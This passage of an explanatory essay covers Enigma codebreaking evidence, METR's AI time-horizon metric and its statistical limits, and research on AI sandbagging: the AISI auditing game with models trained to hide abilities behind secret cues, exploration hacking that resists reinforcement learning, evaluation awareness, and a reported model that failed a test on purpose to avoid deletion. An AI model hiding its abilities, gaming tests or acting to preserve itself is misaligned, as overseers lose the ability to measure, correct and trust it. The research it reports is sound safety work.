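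The Allies' own experience suggests that results at sea were weak evidence that a cipher was being read. The Germans were reading the main Allied convoy cipher. The Americans suspected this after a successful attack on a convoy in February 1943, because the U-boats had shifted their lines at the last minute. The U.S. Navy's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* says that they couldn't prove it at the time. In March an American officer saw a decrypted German message that cancelled an order only a few hours old and sent the U-boats on a very different course. He then found the Allied message that had just diverted the convoy. The match between the two messages provided evidence that losses alone couldn't. Even so, according to the same history, the replacement cipher came into use only on 10 June.

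The Germans had better evidence than their losses, but they never combined it. In 1939 their army had captured Polish papers containing decrypted Enigma messages, which proved that somebody had once read the cipher. The army tightened its procedures and concluded that the problem was over. Meyer says that the navy apparently never learned of this and that the armed forces' high command never saw the 1943 report from Washington, because an order restricted who could know what. When two Polish officers in a prison camp confirmed the pre-war success, the German cryptanalyst who questioned them did not ask how the Poles had done it.

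I am more sympathetic than Ratcliff to the Germans' caution in drawing conclusions from the losses alone, but their broader failure to investigate seems hard to excuse.

Replacing a cipher doesn't require proof that the enemy has broken it. A new rotor with adjustable notches was ready for production in February 1943, and Meyer thinks that any one of several such improvements could have ended the codebreaking. The Germans put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. The navy later gave U-boats individual keys, which came into wide use in late 1944. The British solved only three of these keys, and only for brief periods. The change worked even though the navy had made it mainly for fear of captured keys.

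The Germans could also have tried to break Enigma themselves, as Allied teams did with their own systems. In 1944 the German navy gave this job to a young lieutenant named Frowein, who showed within a few months that someone who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but it was too late for them to make a difference.

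## AI models rated by the length of task they complete

Unlike the German navy, which had only the evidence the war supplied, people who evaluate AI models can choose the tasks, repeat them and check whether each attempt passed. But the scores depend on how hard the tasks are, so a model that scores 60% on one set of programming tasks would score lower on a harder set. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, instead rates them by the length of task they complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually one half.

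### From the stopwatch to the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how task length is measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody succeeded or nobody tried, METR uses an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time.

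A model then attempts each task six to eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR tries out this software beforehand on a separate set of tasks, to bring out what the model can do. A scoring program passes or fails each attempt, and people afterwards review the runs in which the model may have tricked it.

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(*b*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

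Here *t* is the length of the task and *p* is the model's chance of passing it. The fitted *h* and *b* are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*).

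This is the Elo formula in other units, with the task as the opponent. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is close to *h* = 12 hours and *b* = 0.6. With those values, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, the same effect as facing an opponent rated 72 points higher.

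| Task length | METR's curve | Same risk of failure in every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 18% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The right-hand column is based on a different assumption, that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles. The two kinds ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But when both curves have a 12-hour horizon, the chances of success they predict for a 100-hour task differ by a factor of 70. The paper treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants of a model, which seems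 right.

A model with a 12-hour horizon can still be unreliable on short tasks. On METR's curve, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a 50% chance consists of

A model that passes half of its attempts at two-hour tasks might have an even chance on every task, or it might always pass half of the tasks and always fail the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's page, falls between these two cases. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

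Nguyen and Fithian measured the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts at a task were independent, with the success rates that a METR-style curve predicts, all of a model's attempts at a given task would agree about 60% of the time. They agree 83% of the time. An eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little information to the first seven, which affects the error margins. To learn more about a model, METR needs more tasks, which are more expensive than more attempts.

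On METR's curve, success falls more slowly with task length than it would if the risk of failure per hour were constant. One possible reason is that models become less likely to fail the longer they have been working on a task. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the runs that get far are mostly runs at easy tasks. Because both would produce the same curve, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to separate them by comparing repeated runs at the same task, which share its difficulty, using METR's records of some 65,000 runs. The method needs several assumptions, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and none of them can be verified from the data.

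### Where the tasks run out

METR's suite has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the dataset had 19 software engineering tasks estimated at over eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It failed every attempt on only five, and failures are needed to estimate an upper bound on the length of task it can complete.

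METR finds the error margin by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. The first four rows below are from January, and the last is Cotra's figure from March.

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
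| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than on METR's page, which lists about two hours. That figure matches METR's estimate from its older, smaller set of tasks. The lower end of the interval is about half the estimate throughout the table. The upper end gets further from the estimate as the models' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks, because few tasks are left that a stronger model would pass and a weaker one would fail.

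The 31 long tasks can barely distinguish a model with a 12-hour horizon from one with a 24-hour horizon. Suppose that all 31 were 16 hours long and that *b* is 0.6. The first model would solve about 14 of them and the second about 17. If a model's attempts at a task mostly have the same result, each task is close to a single trial, and luck alone would typically move the count by about 2.8 in either direction. Distinguishing the two models with the same 5% error rates as in the chess example would take about 250 such tasks. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing them all would take around 16,000 hours of skilled work.

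In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The suite can show that a model exceeds 16 hours, but not by how much. This ceiling comes from the test, whereas the ceiling on chess ratings probably comes from the game itself. There are plenty of harder software problems, but someone would have to write them up, score them and time people on them.

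### Choices that move the estimate

In March 2026, METR examined how much its figures depend on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. It focused on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the upper limit of its task suite.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes count as passed | about 9 h |
| Corrected for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
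| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model gets extra passes, yet its 50% horizon falls by a quarter. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a curve that predicts a 99.9% chance of success is penalized about ten times as much for such a failure as one that predicts 50%. The best fit therefore has a shallow slope, which keeps the curve high for longer on long tasks, where there is little data to pull it down. Without the careless failures, the slope is steeper, so the 50% horizon drops to nine hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two.

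This also means the 80% horizon isn't a second, independent measurement. METR (2026) had already pointed this out in a January note on the method's limitations. Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times tend to be overestimates, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too long. To correct for this, METR deliberately added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It has little confidence in the result, and the true reduction might be anywhere from zero to 60%.

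When METR leaves out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, most models' horizons change by 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, the largest single change in the table. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.6 always succeeded, while the earlier Opus 4.5 never had. A model that had seen the answers would show such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks in question. Since Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, METR suspects that a handful of tasks has a lot of influence on the result, which would make the horizon less reliable even if the model hadn't seen the answers.

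All the figures in the table are below the headline figure and within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although the last is only just above the lower end. For an observer who wants a cautious lower bound, five hours is a better choice than twelve.

### Longer tasks in November

METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

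These figures don't fit well with the earlier ones. At that pace, the nine months from February to November would allow two and a half doublings, taking a 12-hour horizon to about 68 hours, but the best public model reached only 27. Progress may have been uneven, or the new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones. But METR's own corrections had suggested in March that 12 hours was too high, and a starting point of about five hours would lead to 27 almost exactly.

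Cotra's forecasts show the same uncertainty. In January she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. After seeing a single estimate for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, she called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The November figure is close to her January forecast, but the comparison isn't a fair test because she was predicting results on tasks like those in the old suite, and she had warned that her colleagues might struggle to build tasks that could measure such horizons at all.

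### Why the trend is steadier than the levels

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation. METR's standard method treats these times as exact and ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the successful times alone underestimate the length of a task that some professionals fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

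If all the human times are half as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also half as long as it should be, but the time between doublings stays the same. Similarly, adding 1,000 points to everybody's Elo rating changes no prediction.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose horizons appear to have risen from one hour to 16 in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the "16-hour" tasks really take eight hours, there were only three doublings, and each took more than five months. In January, METR had timed people on just five of its 31 longest tasks, so this kind of error is quite possible. ErnestScribbler raises a related worry about an error in the opposite direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. The public data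 aren't enough to settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the missing data.

Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. When METR added 73 tasks to its suite in January, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

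Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption in METR's curve, that every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, using one flexible curve shared by all the models, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's, mainly for models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

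Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model that uses results on every task and doesn't convert them into hours. After rescaling, these scores follow METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The chart may therefore be a good record of how models' general ability at these tasks has grown, even where "hours" is a poor name for its units. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length as it has so far once tasks exceed 30 hours. It could level off again, which would make horizons shoot up with little real improvement, or rise steeply, which would make them seem to stall.

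### Work that a program can't grade

METR's time horizons mostly come from tasks that a program can score in seconds. Choosing a research direction is harder to score, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then. The main dispute about the chart is whether success on quickly scored tasks predicts success on work like choosing a research direction.

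Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same acceleration. Such a difference is plausible because developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and therefore needs a quick way to recognise success. Answers in programming and mathematics are easy to check.

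The November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to mark, and the researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of benchmark results, welcomed these tasks and wasn't surprised by the outcome. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on work that is hard to score, so models are behind on tasks like these but may still be getting better at them.

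Such tasks also make the score depend on what the markers can understand. Automatic scoring avoids this problem because a program can run a model's code whether or not anybody understands it. When METR's staff mark a proposal, an idea too good for them to recognise loses marks along with the bad ones, as in Manheim's example of the scans. That seems unlikely to explain a complete absence of useful evaluations today, but it would make the same test harder to interpret if models' judgement became better than the markers'.

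METR has found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though at quite different levels. Nathan Witkin, who criticised the chart in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, doesn't accept this as independent support. He told Transformer's readers that many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. Measurements that share a fault can agree and still all be wrong. Human time also isn't always a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time had little relation to models' success at understanding videos, and another team's study that found the same for a broad range of paid work.

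The writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct comparison with real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use among their own staff. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures are about 12 and 9 minutes.

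Much of this gap may come from the comparison itself. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into METR's units, not from a measurement by METR. METR's own 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes in February, and at one doubling every 3.6 months it would have reached between four and five hours by September. Even that estimate is more than 20 times OpenAI's figure.

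Some requests at work are also impossible, or too badly explained for anyone to satisfy, an objection Naam himself lists. Because METR's curve is so shallow, even a few such requests make a large difference. If 15% of requests can't be completed, however short the task, a model has to pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve with a 12-hour horizon, it reaches 94% only on tasks of up to seven minutes, so the 80% horizon shrinks tenfold.

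These points weaken Naam's criticism of the chart more than his criticism of how people use it. Someone who gives a model a vague request wants the work done, and knowing that the model would have completed a clearer request doesn't help them much. METR makes a similar point about its own figures. Its tasks include everything needed to do them, so a two-hour task is about what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. METR's earlier studies found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result is judged rather than only the parts a program can check.

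### Above and below the number

A time horizon is a fairly reliable lower bound on a model's ability to do short, clearly specified software tasks, because a model that passes METR's tests without cheating can do the tasks in them. The supporting software still affects scores, though usually less than it did for GPT-4 Turbo in Project Naptime. When METR switched testing systems in January, GPT-4o and o3 did slightly but significantly worse on the new one, while three other models showed no clear difference.

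The measured horizon is much weaker as an upper bound on what a model can do. The model may do better with different software or a larger budget, and far better on other tasks. It may also be holding back, which would shorten its measured horizon. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. Either project would take one person weeks or months, though both were unusually well specified and the results weren't perfect. She thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such tasks in March.

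Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer work. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them side by side. Fixing a single bug can't usefully be split between people, but most year-long projects consist of smaller pieces that different people can do. If that were true of all long projects, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could take on work of any size, with some of them managing and the others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team, so that work wouldn't count as longer just because it needs more people.

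## AI models trained to hide what they can do

METR's time horizons measure models' capability only if the models perform as well as they can, and testers usually can't check whether they do. To create cases where the answer is known, researchers can train some models to underperform and ask colleagues to identify them.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored below their real ability on some tests unless the red team supplied a secret cue. The researchers could therefore use the cue to measure each model's real ability. A model counted as a concealer only if the cue raised its score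 on some test by at least ten percentage points.

The other three models were not trained to hide what they could do. The red team gave two of them, Baobab and Maple, distracting habits such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, to make it look larger.

A blue team, also of three or four people, had to work out which models were holding back and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours in the first phase to read transcripts, change the models' instructions and examine their internal activity. It then had 80 more hours, when it could also train the models. To win, it had to give every concealer at least a 90% probability of holding back and every honest model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence clear enough for the referee.

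| Model | What it was | Probability of concealment, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest and small | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

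Five models are too few to show that the team did worse than guessing, since guessing by coin toss would get at most one of five right 19% of the time. But a team that tested nothing and judged every model innocent would have got three right. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the blue team exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules rewarded confident accusations.

### Why the transcripts misled the blue team

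In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on black-box tests. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model so well that neither people nor AI tools found anything suspicious in its transcripts. Mahran had proved that such an imitation can exist, but not that anyone could find one. The red team found one through training, but this doesn't show that a model could find one on its own.

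The blue team had done better in a trial game with simpler models. Given 40 hours, it caught one of two concealers by reading transcripts and accused none of the honest models. One of the concealers had learned to underperform from explicit instructions, and some of its mistakes were obviously deliberate.

In the main game, the honest models seemed to be hiding their abilities. Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the blue team knew to be honest and used for comparison. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, and found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An AI tool that read Baobab's transcripts flagged its accuracy of 49.9% as unnaturally close to 50%. The small honest model won or drew 97% of its games of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. Some much larger models did worse, so they seemed to be losing on purpose.

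The team also tried changing the models' instructions, expecting models that were hiding their ability to improve more than honest ones. Honest models often improved just as much. Some prompts were unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses, and honest models sometimes improved on those too. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use the comparison model to judge how an honest model would normally respond.

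Looking inside the models worked somewhat better. The team used *probes*, simple classifiers it had trained to recognise the internal activity of a model instructed to be dishonest. The probes flagged Cedar on many of the tests, but they also flagged double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, then measured its score again. Cedar's scores rose above the level the secret cue had produced. The team ran out of time to do this with Oak on the one test where Oak was hiding its ability. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

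Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so most of that gain came from something else. Honest models also gained. Baobab improved by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the small comparison model improved by 10 on a set of reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always gave the same replies and a model could replay the game it had seen.

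Restoring an ability is easier than detecting that a model concealed it. Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 60% after one demonstration. The model may have been hiding ten points, or it may have learned to format its answers properly. An evaluator measuring what the model can do records 60% in either case, but one trying to show that the model concealed an ability has to tell the two apart. Suppose one model in a hundred conceals an ability, and the demonstration raises the score of every concealer and of one honest model in five. A model whose score rises then has about a 5% chance of being a concealer.

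Setting an upper bound on capability depends on restoring the abilities a model hides. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, its summary of the game, AISI argues that detection is also useful because a model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways. AISI adds that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

### When training might not restore an ability

The game's final round had only two models trained to hide their abilities, both built from the same original model. The method succeeded on both, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with a method that fails on three quarters of such models. However, earlier experiments on similar models also found that a little training restores hidden abilities.

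A more serious doubt is whether models that underperform for reasons of their own would respond in the same way. Cedar and Oak learned to underperform through training, and may not have known they were doing it. Taylor and colleagues think that a model with a goal might adapt to resist the training, for instance by doing well when it suspects it is being trained and holding back otherwise. Such a model might also be easier to catch, because it would have to work out when and how to hold back, and some of that reasoning might be visible.

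Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a reason for optimism. If a model scores badly only because it reasons that it should, training can raise the score just by removing that reasoning. This is much simpler than teaching a new skill, so a few examples should be enough.

However, the training has to include tasks on which the model holds back. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model hides its ability on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is among the five it isn't trained on. In the game, training Cedar on a science question raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points, because it was holding back on both. Training Oak on other tests didn't help with the one that mattered. A model that holds back on a single task may score oddly low on it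 compared with other tasks, but testers will notice this only if they know what scores to expect from a model that isn't holding back.

Someone also has to supply good demonstrations, which becomes harder as models overtake people. On RE-Bench's research tasks, AI agents run the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts do, so an agent that learned to copy the experts might get worse.

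Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it can reinforce a good attempt only if the model makes one. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid such attempts. One model normally passed about 65% of the checks in a set of programming problems, but only about 20% when it saw a particular cue. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. It did restore the performance of models that had received less of this training, and of models that had only been told to underperform on these problems.

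Training on correct examples brought the resistant model back to its normal level in about 100 steps. The examples came from a smaller model, with the poor ones filtered out, so the model that supplies them doesn't have to be stronger than the model being tested. But there has to be a way to recognise good examples. A program can check code, but neither kind of training would help with a task where nobody can produce or recognise a good answer. Jang and colleagues also note that complete, correct examples may not be available for the dangerous tasks that matter most.

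Monitors could distinguish these resistant models from actually weak ones by their answers alone. The resistant models had learned to make deliberate mistakes instead of imitating a weaker model, which probably explains why they were easier to catch than Cedar. Jang and colleagues found that current leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about it. The models mainly lacked a tendency to act on that reasoning.

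Two papers from August 2026 try to restore abilities by changing a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) copies activity from runs in which a model performs honestly into runs in which it holds back. The method needs about 40 matched pairs of such runs, which someone testing a model that is really hiding its abilities might not have. One especially resistant type of model in the paper marks the method's limit. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that such methods require access to a model's weights, which already allows a tester to use ordinary training.

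### What a finite test can certify

These experiments all concern particular models, but Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask what any tester could establish by questioning a model. The tester can choose each question based on earlier answers, but can't inspect or retrain the model. A *task family* is the full set of tasks that a claim covers, such as every sum of two whole numbers. They define a capability as any summary of the model's responses over the whole family, such as its average error or its number of wrong answers. This definition is closer to performance than to capability as Harding and Sharadin understand it, since it doesn't cover what the model would do if it tried.

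A tester can certify average performance on a known distribution of tasks by drawing a random sample. To estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within *ε*, with a probability of error of at most *δ*, a standard bound gives a sufficient sample of

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²).

An estimate accurate to within two percentage points, with a 5% chance of error, takes about 4,600 questions for any model, however large or obscure.

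Often a claim covers several distributions, such as different groups of users. If there are *m* of them, Wu and colleagues prove that a sample proportional to

(1 + *V*) × ln(*m*/*δ*) ÷ *ε*²

is enough to estimate them all. Here *V* measures how poorly the best shared sample fits the distribution that it fits worst. Suppose 1,000 customers each ask about 50 of 100 topics, all equally often. A tester can sample the 100 topics evenly and estimate the accuracy for each customer from the same answers, by counting those on the customer's own topics double and ignoring the rest. In this case *V* is at most 1. If every customer asked about a topic that nobody else asked about, *V* would be 999, and the tester would in effect need a separate sample for each customer.

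Certifying that a model is right everywhere is much harder. Suppose each task is a string of *n* binary digits, so that there are 2ⁿ tasks, and the tester wants to know the number of wrong answers to within *M*. Wu and colleagues prove that no tester who asks *T* questions can do this with a probability of at least two thirds for every model, if

*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ ÷ 4.

The proof compares a model that never errs with one that errs on 2*M* + 1 consecutive tasks, starting at a random place. The chance that any of the *T* questions falls among those tasks is at most 1 in 4. If none does, every answer is correct and the tester has the same evidence about both models. An estimate of *M* errors or fewer is then too low for the faulty model by more than *M*, and any higher estimate is too high for the perfect one by more than *M*. Considering only simple models doesn't help the tester, because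 the faulty model only has to check whether a task lies between two fixed numbers.

A model could be asked to add about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different pairs of 32-bit numbers. Testing it on 2.3 trillion of these sums would not be enough to count its errors to within a million. If it answered that many random sums correctly, the rule of three would put its error rate below about 1.3 in a trillion. That is an excellent bound on its average performance, but the model might still get two million sums wrong.

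The theorem covers a broad class of models, and a tester who knows more about the model can do better. Suppose the tester knows that the model picks some of the digits and reports whether their sum is odd or even, but doesn't know whether it picks the right ones. Any wrong choice gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a tester who asks ten random questions would miss the fault only once in 1,024 times.

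The proof also works if we count displays of a dangerous ability instead of wrong answers. A tester who sees no such display in trillions of questions can't rule out that the model would produce one in response to a few rare inputs. The red team's cues were inputs of this kind for Cedar and Oak, since they unlocked both models' full performance. But the theorem shows only that some possible models would escape the tester, not that a given model is likely to, and it doesn't apply to testers who can retrain the model.

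It also leaves out abilities that a model would show only after further training. No input reveals such an ability, so even a tester who tried every input would find nothing. The positive result certifies only average performance on the distribution that the tester sampled. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, the two are different distributions, and a sample from one doesn't certify performance on the other.

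### Arguments from inability

AI developers need to rule out dangerous abilities when they make a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an *inability argument*, the claim that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes inability arguments from arguments that a capable system is adequately controlled, or that people can trust it not to do harm.

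*Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual steps for showing that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous. A red team lists ways that users or the system could cause a catastrophe, then designs *proxy tasks* that a system must be able to do to carry out any of those plans. Developers train the system on these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it is too weak. This conclusion also requires that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the system are, and that the system won't acquire the ability while it is in use.

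The argument therefore needs a genuine upper bound, which Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't provide. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) lists four assumptions behind it:

- The developers have thought of every ability that could lead to the harm.
- The tests cover those abilities, or failure on the existing tests predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tests are realistic enough to predict behaviour in real use.
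- The testers have brought out nearly everything the system can do.

If the four assumptions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. If they weren't independent, it could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Proving beyond doubt that every test had a harmless result wouldn't raise these figures.

The fourth assumption includes the condition that the system isn't sandbagging, and the paper offers three ways to argue for it. One is to try to show that the system isn't capable of sandbagging. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and it would be circular in a test of the abilities that sandbagging requires. Another is to monitor the system's reasoning, if it is visible, for signs that the system intends to underperform. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make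 such monitoring possible are weakening.

The remaining option is to prevent sandbagging, mainly by training on examples of the best possible behaviour. The examples have to suit the model. If a model solves physics problems best by running simulations, training it on exact mathematical solutions could make it look weaker than it is. Developers can also test a series of models of increasing size and investigate any unexpected dip in performance, although some abilities may appear abruptly and make the trend hard to predict.

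In 2024, developers relied mainly on inability arguments, which, according to the paper, were likely to become harder to make as systems improved. If tests reveal that a system has a dangerous ability, the developer can't use an inability argument and has to argue from control or trust instead.

### Models that suspect a test

There is little evidence so far that models sandbag on their own initiative. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a less clear case. A model worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody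 had instructed it to preserve itself.

Models can suspect that they are being tested. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure would matter less if the model were equally suspicious in real use, because it then couldn't use its suspicion to behave differently in tests. How often a model mentions being tested may also be a poor measure of how well it can recognise a test. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being in one in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned being in one in 11% of interactions.

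A run of failures is much weaker evidence that a model is incapable if the model recognises nearly every test. Suppose a capable model succeeds in 80% of the tests it attempts and deliberately fails any it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, each independently of the others, it will succeed in 16% of them and have about a 0.5% chance of failing 30 in a row. If it recognises 99%, that chance rises to 79%. A model that always recognised tests would be the agent in the earlier Bayesian example, whose failures lower the probability of capability only to a fixed floor.

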